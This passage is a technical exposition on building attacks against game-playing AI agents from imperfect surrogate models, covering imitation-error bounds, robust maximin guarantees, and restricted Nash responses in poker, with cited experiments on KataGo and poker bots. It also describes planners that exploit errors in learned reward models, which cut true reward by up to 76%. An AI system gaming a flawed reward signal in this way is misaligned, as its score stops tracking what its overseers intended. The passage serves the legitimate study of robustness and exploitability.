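An attacker that builds its surrogate by imitation usually knows how often, on average, the surrogate picks the victim's move in recorded games. The bounds use the largest disagreement in any state, which can be much higher than the average disagreement. For example, a surrogate that matches 99% of recorded moves could be wrong in every position of some unusual kind that makes up 1% of the recorded positions. If the attacker can steer the game into those positions, it may spend most of the game where the surrogate is always wrong.

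The argument can use an average of the surrogate's error instead of the largest error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states a given policy visits inside the model. For an attacker, these are the positions it reaches in its own games against the surrogate. The attacker cannot measure this average before it has a policy, and the average shifts as training changes that policy. Records of the victim's games against ordinary opponents cover the wrong positions for estimating it.

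Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, isolate the problem in a game with only three states. In the first state, one player decides whether play goes to the second or the third. Sound play always leads to the second, so records of sound play never include the third. In the third state, the players face a version of matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. An expert who knew how often to choose each would profit if the opponent moved to the third state. An imitator has no record of what to do there, so the opponent can move there and exploit the imitator.

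Freihaut and colleagues are concerned with the imitator's losses. An attacker that trains on the imitator has a different problem, because the real victim does not share the imitator's weakness. Suppose the attacker wins 30% of games on the normal route, against both the imitator and the victim. On the detour, it wins 80% against the imitator but only 10% against the victim, which can play well there. Even though the imitator matches every recorded move, training on it teaches the attacker to take the detour every time, so the attacker wins 10% of games against the victim instead of 30%.

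More records of the same kind would not solve this. Freihaut and colleagues prove that the number of records an imitator needs grows at least in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which compares how often a best-responding opponent reaches a state with how often that state appears in the data. If such an opponent can reach a state that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite, and no number of records lets a method that learns only from them guarantee a policy that is hard to exploit.

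*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar gap for a mediator that learns from an expert how to recommend actions to a group. If everyone follows the recommendations in a game of H steps, an average imitation error of ε causes a loss at most proportional to εH². If one member deviates, the loss can grow in proportion to H even when the mediator copied the expert perfectly in every state the expert visited. The paper bounds this loss when the expert visits every state with probability at least β, but the bound for ordinary imitation includes a factor of 1/β, which can grow exponentially with H.

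The copy's own mistakes can also lead it into positions unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. This can happen with a cloned opponent model like the one that the agent in *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) responds to.

An imitator can do better in unrecorded positions that resemble recorded ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, replace coverage of individual states with coverage of features, the properties a learner uses to describe them. The feature version of the coefficient can be small even when the records miss some states. The features still have to capture what matters for play. If every position had the same description, coverage would be perfect, but the description would usually be useless for predicting moves.

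The attacker can instead ask the victim what it would do in the positions that arise during training. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this whose data requirements do not depend on the coverage coefficient. Viano and colleagues report that their interactive method clearly outperformed plain imitation at tic-tac-toe and Connect4. The imitator in *Imitating Opponent to Win* gets some of the same benefit by learning from the victim's games against the current attacker. These methods all require continued access to the victim, and an attacker with unlimited access could train against the victim directly.

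### Optimisation favours the surrogate's mistakes

Even when the surrogate's errors are random, the attack that scores best against it tends to do worse against the real victim. Suppose an attacker compares 100 attacks, each of which would win 40% of games against the real victim. Against the surrogate, each attack's win rate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 100 will then appear to win about 65% of games, and the extra 25 points are entirely error. If the attacks differ in real strength, the errors can also make a weaker one score best.

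Systematic errors are worse, because the attacker can learn to trigger them reliably. The Go attacker found such an error when it won by seki against a copy of KataGo that could not pass. Reinforcement learning researchers call this "model exploitation", a phrase that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces to papers from 2018 and 2019.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. Their surrogate is a reward model, which learns from human or simulated preferences how good a robot's behaviour is. At each step, the planner generates 256 action sequences close to what a model that imitates recorded behaviour would do. The reward model scores them, and the robot carries out the first action of their weighted average. A harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring sequences. The planner used the simulation's true physics, so errors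 in predicting movement could not explain the results.

Harder search cut the true reward by up to 76%, although the reward models still agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out preference labels. On a running task called HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the true reward from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward model, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward. In a drawer-opening task with 300 human labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, while the harder searches never opened it. With 2,000 simulated labels, harder search no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, but on the other robot-arm task, sliding a plate, it still cut the true reward from 977 to 319.

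Some losses had causes other than the surrogate. On a hopping task, searching harder reduced the score even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls.

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how misleading the selection can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the surrogate's error across the candidate plans. The real gain from selecting plans, compared with picking one at random, differs from the apparent gain by at most

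σ × √(N/k − 1),

where the planner spreads its choice evenly over the k highest-scoring of N plans. An error that is the same for every plan does not matter, because it leaves the order unchanged. Keeping the best 128 of 256 plans gives a multiplier of 1, while choosing only the single best gives about 16. Considering more plans can therefore weaken the guarantee. If the scores follow a bell curve, the apparent advantage of the top plan grows only with the square root of log N, while the possible error grows with the square root of N.

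This formula also applies to surrogates other than reward models. For an attacker, the plans are candidate attacks, and the error is the difference between an attack's score against the surrogate and its score against the victim. The losses may differ in size between the robot experiments and games, where the surrogate is an opponent that responds to the attacker.

The surrogate's error must be measured on the attacks the attacker is considering. Bakshi and Bose estimated it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked by true reward, and set the strength of the search accordingly. On two robot-arm tasks, this kept 86% to 94% of the imitated policy's reward, though it was overly cautious where search would have helped. Collecting new labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. An attacker with limited access to the victim could similarly use its few games to try the leading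 attacks from training, rather than to record more of the victim's ordinary play.

### When a poor surrogate is enough

The worst-case bounds count every disagreement between the surrogate and the victim, including those that have no effect on the attack. Two small games show how an attack can succeed despite a very inaccurate surrogate.

In the first game, the victim makes 20 opening moves, each left or right, that don't affect the result. The attacker can then offer bait. If the victim takes it, the attacker wins; if not, the attacker loses. If the attacker offers none, each side wins half the time. The surrogate always opens left and takes the bait 90% of the time, while the real victim always opens right and takes it 80% of the time. The total variation distance between their openings is 1, the largest possible, so the general bound is useless. Yet offering bait is the best attack on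 both opponents, and it wins 80% of games against the real victim.

The surrogate is good enough here because the victim shares the error that the attack exploits. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups is a real example, since it persists with or without search. A shared error does not guarantee that the attack carries over, though. The attacker in the small game has trained only against opponents that open left, so its network could learn to offer the bait only after a left opening. That would not hurt its results in training, but it would ruin the attack on the real victim. Some of the Go attackers did overfit to the versions of KataGo they trained against.

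The second game gives the attacker two ways to win. A siege succeeds only if the victim makes the wrong choice 100 times in a row, while an ambush requires a single wrong choice. The surrogate and the victim differ by 0.05 in every state:

| Attack | Victim decisions that matter | Wins against the surrogate | Wins against the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege | 100 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Ambush | 1 | 90% | 85% |

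During the siege, the surrogate always chooses wrongly and the victim does so 95% of the time, so the victim's chance of making all 100 mistakes is 0.95^100. The ambush's win probability falls by only five points. In general, if an attack depends on k victim decisions, the coupling argument shows that the win probability changes by at most 1 − (1−ε)^k, however many other moves the victim makes. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 14 points for three decisions and more than 99 for a hundred.

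The surrogate is accurate enough for the ambush to work on the real victim, but an attacker trained to maximise its wins against the surrogate will learn the siege. To learn the ambush instead, it would have to accept a lower score against the surrogate in exchange for an attack that depends on fewer of the surrogate's moves.

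## What a worst-case guarantee over a class of victims says

An attacker that is unsure which victim it will face can train for the worst of several possible victims instead of a single surrogate. It first chooses a policy class Π, a set of victim policies that it hopes includes the real one. For each attack α, it finds the lowest average score that α gets against any member of Π. It then picks the attack whose lowest score is highest:

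maximum over α of the minimum over ν in Π of u(α, ν).

This is the maximin problem. In the last example, if the class contains only the surrogate and the real victim, the siege's lowest score is 0.6% and the ambush's is 85%, so the attacker would choose the ambush.

Let g be the lowest score of the chosen attack. If the real victim ν* belongs to Π, then

u(α, ν*) ≥ minimum over ν in Π of u(α, ν) = g,

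because the minimum of a set of numbers is no larger than any of them. That is the whole proof. Training does not appear in it, so it makes no difference which members of Π the attacker practised against. The result also holds for attacks that are not the best available, as long as g is the attack's true minimum. The guarantee is an average over games, and any single game can go worse.

Operations researchers have studied this problem since 1973 as robust Markov decision processes, in which the decision-maker knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set. Each victim policy ν determines the transition probabilities Tν that the attacker faces, so a class of victims determines a set of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) collects the main theory, and most of it applies directly to attackers.

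### An example with two victims

Suppose the class has two victims and the attacker knows three attacks. The table gives the share of games each attack wins. The last row is for an attacker that picks A or B at random before each game.

| Attack | Against victim 1 | Against victim 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A with probability 3/7, B with 4/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

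An attacker trained only on victim 1 learns A, and one trained only on victim 2 learns B. Neither would learn C, which has the best guarantee.

If the attacker plays A with probability p and B otherwise, it scores 0.2 + 0.7p against victim 1 and 0.8 − 0.7p against victim 2. The guarantee is the lower of these two scores. Raising one score lowers the other, so the guarantee is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/7, where both are 0.5. Adding C to the mix cannot raise the guarantee above 0.55, because A and B each average 0.5 over the two victims, C averages 0.55, and the lower of two scores cannot exceed their average.

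A common shortcut is to train against all the victims in fixed proportions. If each victim appears in half the training games, the attacker learns C. But if victim 1 appears in 70% of them, the attacker learns A, which has the best average (0.66) but wins only 10% of games against victim 2. C has the best average only when victim 1's share of the games is between about 42% and 56%. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) makes the same point about agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners: training on a fixed distribution of partners ensures the best score only for that distribution.

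Whether an attack is optimised for the average victim or the hardest ones can matter a lot in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, made small changes to images of handwritten digits so that four image classifiers would misread them. When they optimised the average effect on the four classifiers, 48% of the images fooled all four. When they put more weight on whichever classifiers were hardest to fool, 90% of the images fooled all four.

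Finding the hardest proportions is not always enough to find a policy with the best guarantee. Villin and colleagues show that, for a finite set of partners and games of limited length, a learner that can randomise can guarantee exactly what the best response scores against the hardest mix. However, several policies may be best responses to that mix, and some of them may have poor guarantees. Without C in the table, the hardest mix weights the two victims equally, and A and B both average 0.5 against it. Training on this mix could settle on A, which guarantees only 0.1.

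### How the guarantee can fail

The guarantee applies only if the real victim belongs to Π. Suppose a third victim, outside Π, loses 10% of its games to C but 70% to A. C's guarantee does not cover this victim, and the attacker would have done better against it by training on victim 1 alone.

The way researchers define a class can also leave out realistic cases. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for simulated walking robots to withstand adversaries that add their own actions to the controller's. These adversaries cannot reproduce large changes in friction or in the mass of the robot's parts, so even a guarantee over all of them would not cover a robot on an unusually slippery floor.

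An attacker that builds Π from records can at least give the guarantee a probability. If its procedure produces a Π that contains the real victim 95% of the time, the guarantee holds at least 95% of the time, a result that Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. Suppose a poker player has folded to a bluff in 240 of 400 recorded hands, and the bluff wins one chip if the player folds and loses one otherwise. At the observed folding rate of 60%, the estimated profit is 0.20 chips a hand. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 65%, and the guaranteed profit, which assumes the low end, is only about 0.10.

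If the attack depends on 100 such situations, all 100 intervals have to be right at once. For that to happen with 95% probability, each interval must extend about 8.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which lowers the guaranteed profit from each bluff to about 0.03.

The attacker also has to find the victim in the class against which it does worst. With two victims, it can play each many times, leaving only sampling error. With an infinite class, it has to search, and if it misses the worst victim, it overestimates its guarantee. Exploitability estimates err in the opposite direction, because an imperfect attacker underestimates how exploitable a victim is.

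Vinitsky and colleagues trained a controller together with a single adversary, then froze the controller and trained new adversaries against it. The new adversaries were able to exploit it. They illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind can then topple it. Training with a population of adversaries made the controllers harder to exploit.

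Finding the worst member can be intractable even for a single fixed attack. In one of Grand-Clément's proofs, the attacker scores whenever the game returns to its starting state, so the worst member is the one that delays the return longest. The longest possible delay comes from a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning. Deciding whether a network contains such a tour is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that even approximating the worst case is NP-hard for sets without special structure.

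The rules and the scoring also have to match. For example, a guarantee for the passing attack on KataGo would be useless under scoring rules that awarded the same final board to KataGo. If the two scoring systems never differ by more than δ for any pair of policies, the guarantee falls by at most δ. An attacker who is unsure of the rules can include several possible versions in the class, because the transition probabilities depend on the rules as well as on the victim. A robot attacker on a floor of unknown friction, for instance, could take its worst case over several levels of friction.

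Finally, the victim may change. If it learns between games but plays each whole game as some member of Π, the guarantee still holds, because the attack averages at least g against whichever member it faces. If the developers retrain it into a policy outside Π, the guarantee no longer applies. A victim that adapts during a game is a single policy with memory, and the guarantee covers it only if that policy is in Π.

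### Victims that choose once and victims that switch

A guarantee over finitely many victims also covers a victim that picks a member of the class at random before each game and plays as that member. If it picks victim i with probability wᵢ, the attack's average score is the sum of wᵢ × u(α, νᵢ). Each u(α, νᵢ) is at least the guaranteed score g, so their weighted average is too. The attacker does not need to know the probabilities or which member it is facing.

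Switching between members of the class during a game is different. In a ten-round game adapted from one of Grand-Clément's examples, the victim leaves either its left or its right side open each round, and the attacker scores a point if it picks the open side. The class has two victims, one that always leaves its left side open and one that always leaves its right side open. The best attack guesses in the first round, then keeps picking the side that was open. It averages 9.5 points against either victim, and also against one that tosses a coin before the game to choose which of the two to be.

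Now suppose the victim leaves its left side open in the first round and its right side open in the other nine. In every round it does what one of the two members would do, yet the attack averages only half a point. If the victim can switch after every round, no attacker can guarantee more than five points on average, which it gets by guessing at random each round. Memory no longer adds the 4.5 points it added against a victim that could not switch.

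Such failures can also occur when the attacker doesn't rely on memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision-maker has no choices at all. The game has two states, and the decision-maker scores whenever the game stays in the same state for another step. One set of dynamics always leads to the first state, and the other always leads to the second. Under either one, the decision-maker scores at every step, except possibly the first. But if an opponent alternates between them, the state changes at every step and the decision-maker never scores.

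### Classes with a free choice in every state

An attacker can cover switching victims by including them all in the class. For each state, the attacker lists the action probabilities the victim might use there, including any mixture of them. The class contains every policy that picks from the list in each state, regardless of what it picks in other states. Such a class is called rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, in which any allowed width can go with any allowed height.

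The worst case over a rectangular class is much easier to compute, because the worst choice in one state does not restrict the choices in others. Let V(s) be the most that the attacker can guarantee from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = maximum over the attacker's action probabilities in s of the minimum over the victim's allowed probabilities in s of (the average reward now + γ × the average of V(s′)).

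The attacker starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies this equation to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it to a hundredth of its starting size. Updating each state means solving a small zero-sum game. Shapley used the same method for stochastic games, and Grand-Clément describes the correspondence in detail. The resulting attack needs no memory, and its guarantee holds even if the victim changes its choice each time the game returns to a state.

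By contrast, Grand-Clément notes that finding the best guarantee against just two arbitrary sets of dynamics is NP-hard. Adding more victims to the class can therefore make the problem easier. Go and full-size poker have too many states for these sweeps, so attackers in those games must use trained approximations.

The calculation also depends on whether the victim sees the attacker's action before choosing its own or both move at once. A 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example in which the player can guarantee an average reward of 75 if its opponent must commit first, but only 55 if the opponent sees the player's action. An attacker that ignored this difference in that example could overestimate its guarantee by 20.

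Rectangular classes are pessimistic because they include combinations of behavior that no real victim may have. Suppose an attacker can set one trap in the opening and another in the endgame, and wins if either works. One possible victim falls for the opening trap 80% of the time and the endgame trap 10% of the time. The other has these figures reversed. The attacker wins 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% of its games against either. But the smallest rectangular class containing both also includes a victim that falls for each trap only 10% of the time, which neither of the original two does. The attacker wins only 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of its games against that victim, so it can guarantee no more than 19% over the rectangular class.

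The 19% is still a valid guarantee for the original pair, because the larger class contains them both. In a 2005 paper quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), Garud Iyengar used this relation to justify working with an opponent that can choose again at every visit to a state. The worst case for this opponent is a lower bound on the worst case for one that must make the same choice every time, and solving the problem with the fixed-choice opponent is NP-hard. A less pessimistic class would generally require a different method, since *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this kind of state-by-state calculation works, in general, only for rectangular sets.

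### The price of a larger class

Adding victims to a class can lower an attack's minimum but never raise it, so the best guarantee either falls or stays the same as the class grows. When the class contains every possible policy, the maximin problem defines the value of the game, v. The attacker can then do no better than play its half of an equilibrium, which does not target any particular victim's weaknesses.

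The guarantee drops to v if even one victim in the class plays an equilibrium policy, because that victim never loses more than v on average.

This can happen quickly in rock-paper-scissors. For example, the class could contain every victim within a given total variation distance of the earlier surrogate, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Largest distance from the surrogate | Best guarantee per game | Attack that achieves it |
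|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | Always paper |
| 0.05 | +0.15 | Always paper |
| 0.10 | +0.07 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 |
| 0.15 | +0.02 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 |
| 0.17 or more | 0 | One third each |

At a distance of one sixth from the surrogate, the class first includes the victim that plays each action a third of the time, and the attacker can no longer guarantee a profit. The real victim in the earlier example, which favoured scissors, is 0.25 away, so a class defined by distance and wide enough to include it guarantees no profit. The class containing only the surrogate and the real victim guaranteed about +0.08, so knowing which victims are possible can give the attacker a better guarantee than knowing how far the real one might be from the surrogate.

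In poker, an attacker can set this balance by computing a restricted Nash response. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes this as the best reply to a model of the opponent among strategies that risk no more than a chosen amount.

### Victims near the class

If the real victim is not in Π but differs only slightly from some member ν₁, part of the guarantee survives. Let L be the most that the attack's score can change between the two, from the value bound in the previous section. Then

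u(α, ν*) ≥ u(α, ν₁) − L ≥ g − L.

With 100 victim moves and a difference of 0.1%, L is 9.5 percentage points, so attack C's guarantee falls from 55% to 45.5%. With a difference of 1%, L is 63 points, which is more than 55, so C has no guarantee left. But if C depends on only three of the victim's decisions, a 1% difference lowers the guarantee by at most three points.

The attacker can keep its original attack when these nearby victims are added to the class, without solving the maximin problem again. The attack still guarantees at least g − L against the enlarged class, and no attack can guarantee more than g, because the enlarged class contains Π. The original attack is therefore within L of the best possible guarantee. When L is small, the attacker gains more by adding victims of a different kind to the class than by adding small variations on those already in it.

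### What an attack's success or failure proves

If an attack α scores more than v against a victim over enough games to rule out luck, the victim has a weakness. This is true whether the attacker found α by training on the victim, training on a poor surrogate or guessing. The conclusion applies to the version of the victim that played, with the search effort and rules used in that test.

An attack's success does not measure how well the victim plays in general. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard an exploit is to find, for example by how much training the attacker needs. Success does not show that the attacker is strong either, since the cyclic attacker that beat KataGo played at a beginner's level against humans. Even ordinary matches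 have this limitation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) notes that tournaments between poker programs can establish only their relative strength, not their absolute strength.

When an attack trained on a surrogate fails against the real victim, that is very weak evidence that the victim is robust. The attack may have relied on a weakness that only the surrogate had, and the victim may have a different one that nobody has looked for. In the rock-paper-scissors example, always playing paper failed against the real victim, but always playing rock would have worked.

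A failed attack on the victim itself is better evidence, but its strength depends on the attack method. *DeepStack* (2017) tested a program of the same name, which plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with local best response, an attack that uses the program's own action probabilities and assumes that nobody will bet again after the current decision. Against programs from the annual computer poker competition, the attack won four times what it would have won if they had folded every hand, but against DeepStack it lost more than 0.35 big blinds a hand. The paper suggests that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses requires an attack that looks further ahead.

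Timbers and colleagues' results are a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The researchers compared local best response with their trained attackers in the cut-down version of no-limit hold'em. Against the player that always calls, local best response found 99.1% of the exploitability and the trained attacker found 69%. Against a player that acts at random, local best response found only 64.6%, while the trained attacker found 98.9%. Each method missed around a third of the exploitability in a case where the other found almost all of it. Running several kinds of attack is therefore more informative than repeating one, although a successful attack could still exist even if they all failed.

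An exact calculation on a surrogate can give an upper limit on how exploitable the real victim is. If no attack's score changes by more than G between the surrogate and the victim, their exploitabilities differ by at most G. Suppose the victim makes 100 moves per game and the surrogate disagrees with it on 0.1% of moves, which makes G about 9.5 percentage points. If the best response to the surrogate wins 55% of games, no attacker can win more than 64.5% against the victim. The 55% must come from a true best response or another proven upper limit on attackers' scores against the surrogate, because a trained attacker's win rate doesn't rule out a stronger attacker.

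If the victim's exploitability is proven to be at most e, then u(α, ν) ≤ v + e for every attack α, including attacks that nobody has invented, so the attacker's choice of surrogate doesn't matter. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proves such a limit for Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em. Even a best-responding opponent can win only about a thousandth of a big blind a hand on average. In the University of Alberta's announcement, *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling explains that someone who played this best response at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands) still could not be 95% confident of being ahead because of skill and not luck.

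Cepheus's guarantee covers every attacker that follows the rules of that game. Other guarantees are narrower. For example, Liu and colleagues measure a victim's robustness only against attackers with a set degree of partial control over the opposing agent. A victim that is safe against an attacker controlling 10% of the opposing agent's moves may still lose badly to one controlling all of them.

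## Hedging between the surrogate and the worst case in poker

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, the game that Cepheus plays, an attacker can win heavily against the program it targets and lose to almost every other. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured this by building attackers for seven poker programs and playing each attacker against all seven. They then introduced a way for an attacker to use its model of the victim while limiting its losses if the model is wrong.

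The results are in millibets a hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. If one player is better than another by 10 millibets a hand, it takes more than a million hands to be 95% sure that the better player will be ahead.

### From action counts to a best response

The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, which was too many for a best-response calculation at the time. Johanson and colleagues therefore worked in a smaller game, with 6.45 billion states, that treats hands of similar strength as identical. In each betting round they sorted hands into five groups by strength, subdividing the groups from the round before. The betting rules stay the same, so an attacker can use a strategy from the small game in the real one.

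They call their attack a frequentist best response and build it in four steps:

1. Record the victim playing about five million hands of the full game against a trivial opponent that calls or raises at random. This opponent takes the victim through a wide range of betting sequences. Records of the victim playing itself, or a near-equilibrium program, are much less efficient.
2. For each action the victim took, find the matching situation in the small game and add one to the count for that action.
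3. Turn the counts for each situation into probabilities, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. In situations that never came up, the model always calls.
4. Compute the best response to the model. Because the model is fixed, one pass through the small game is enough, working back from the end of each hand and choosing the action with the highest average payoff.

The model is the surrogate here. It can be wrong because the counts are small, because the victim distinguishes hands that the small game merges, or because the victim would not call where the model calls by default.

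### Best responses against other programs

Two of the seven programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, together formed the winner of the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298 are near-equilibrium programs produced by a single method. A60 and A80 are very weak programs from failed attempts at exploitative play. An eighth program, CFR5, is an approximate equilibrium of the same small game and uses no opponent model.

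The results form a transfer matrix, a table of every attacker against every victim. Each row is an attacker, named after its target, and each entry is that attacker's winnings in millibets per hand. The diagonal holds the pairs that were trained together.

| Target | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −144 | −210 | −129 |
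| PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 | −36 | −23 | −48 | −97 | −14 |
| A60 | −442 | −499 | 2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −377 | −620 | −142 |
| A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1,048 | −251 | −231 | −266 | −331 | −148 |
| S1239 | −20 | 105 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −32 | −87 | 3 |
| S1399 | −43 | 38 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −46 | −109 | −11 |
| S2298 | −39 | 51 | −50 | −26 | 42 | 50 | 33 | −41 | 2 |
| None (CFR5) | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |

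Every attacker beats its own target, but the attackers lose 42 of their 49 match-ups against other programs. The response to PsOpti4 wins 137 millibets a hand from PsOpti4, where the previous best was 75. It loses an average of 167 millibets a hand to the other seven programs, which brings its average across all eight to a loss of 129.

A60 loses 2,170 millibets a hand to the attacker built for it, nearly three times what it would lose by always folding. But the other six attackers all lose to A60, by 48 to 557 millibets a hand. A best response can keep any weakness that the opponent it was built against never exploits, so even a bad player can profit from those weaknesses. CFR5 is designed to avoid them and beats A60, but by only 93 millibets a hand.

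The same algorithm produced S1399 and S1239 in the same abstract game, and they differ only in how long it ran. The response to S1239 wins 106 from S1239, while the response to S1399 wins only 75 from S1239. An attacker that modelled a slightly different version of its opponent would therefore have won almost 30% less than one that modelled the opponent itself.

### The restricted Nash response

Suppose the attacker has modelled an old version of the victim and expects the new version to play 75% of its hands the same way. It knows nothing about the other 25%, so it prepares for the worst there. Johanson and colleagues turn this into a class of victims. Before each hand, the victim follows the model μ with probability p, and otherwise plays some policy ω, which can be anything. The restricted Nash response is the attack α with the best guarantee over this class:

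maximum over α of the minimum over ω of [p × u(α, μ) + (1 − p) × u(α, ω)].

With p = 0 this is equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

To compute it, Johanson and colleagues add a coin toss to the start of the game. With probability p the victim must play the model for that hand, and otherwise it plays freely. The attacker never sees the result, so it must use one strategy for both cases. Any method for finding equilibria can solve this modified game. They used counterfactual regret minimization, in which both players repeatedly shift towards the actions that would have done better so far, and each response took less than a day to compute on a single processor. The free policy ω is a best response to the attacker, so it punishes every risk the attacker takes, which an ordinary equilibrium player would not do.

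The earlier rock-paper-scissors example is small enough to solve by hand. The surrogate plays rock half the time, and the real victim plays scissors half the time.

| p | Restricted Nash response | Score against the surrogate | Worst possible loss | Score against the real victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
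| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

In the middle row, the attacker wins a third less against the surrogate and loses two thirds less to the real victim. A cruder way to hedge is to choose at random, before each game, between the best response and the equilibrium. An attacker that chose the best response a third of the time would also risk losing 0.33, but it would win only 0.08 from the surrogate, half as much as the attacker in the middle row.

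### Why no equally safe strategy does better

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if it can never score more than ε below a safe value, here the game's value v. An attacker willing to risk ε wants the ε-safe strategy that scores highest against its model. Their method for finding it was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response is always a highest-scoring ε-safe strategy against the model, where ε is the response's own exploitability.

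If p = 1, the response is a best response to the model, so no strategy scores higher against the model. For p between 0 and 1, let α be the restricted Nash response, ε its exploitability and ω the free policy it faces in the solved game.

1. The free policy cannot change what happens when the victim follows the model, so it does as much damage as possible in the remaining hands. There it holds α to v − ε. In total α scores p × u(α, μ) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
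2. Let β be any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε. No opponent can hold β below v − ε, and that includes ω. In total β scores at least p × u(β, μ) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
3. Since α is a best response to this mixture of μ and ω, its total is at least as high as β's. Subtracting (1 − p)(v − ε) from both and dividing by p leaves u(α, μ) ≥ u(β, μ).

The attacker chooses p rather than ε, so it must solve the game and then compute how exploitable the resulting strategy is. Repeating this for several values of p gives a range of strategies, each the best available against the model for its level of exploitability.

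### Hedged responses against the same programs

Johanson and colleagues chose p for each target so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets a hand. They then repeated the tournament.

| Target | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 112 | 39 | 9 | 63 | 61 | −1 | −23 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 26 | 234 | 72 | 34 | 59 | 59 | 1 | −28 | 57 |
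| A60 | −17 | 63 | 582 | −22 | 37 | 39 | −9 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | −7 | 66 | 22 | 293 | 11 | 12 | 0 | −29 | 46 |
| S1239 | 38 | 130 | 68 | 31 | 111 | 106 | 9 | −20 | 59 |
| S1399 | 31 | 136 | 66 | 29 | 105 | 112 | 6 | −24 | 58 |
| S2298 | 21 | 137 | 72 | 30 | 77 | 76 | 31 | −11 | 54 |
| None (CFR5) | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |

The attackers now win 36 of the 49 match-ups off the diagonal, up from seven, and more than half of their losses are to CFR5. The heaviest loss falls from 701 to 45. The attackers' winnings drop most against the weakest programs. The attacker built for A60 wins 582 from it instead of 2,170, which is still six times what CFR5 wins.

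Hedging removes most of the problem between the near-twins. The hedged response to S1399 wins 105 from S1239, only 6 less than the 111 won by the hedged response built for S1239. The full best response to S1239 won slightly less, 106. It was optimal only against the counted model, so it was probably exploiting some errors in the counts.

It is less clear whether hedging beats playing without a model. CFR5 averages 56, and four of the seven hedged attackers average more, but these averages include each attacker's own target. Against the other seven programs, every hedged attacker does worse than CFR5 does against the same seven (counting CFR5 as breaking even with itself). The gap is 2 millibets for the response to S1239 and 47 for the response to A80. A single hedged response therefore does better than CFR5 if the victim is the modelled program or a close relative, and worse otherwise.

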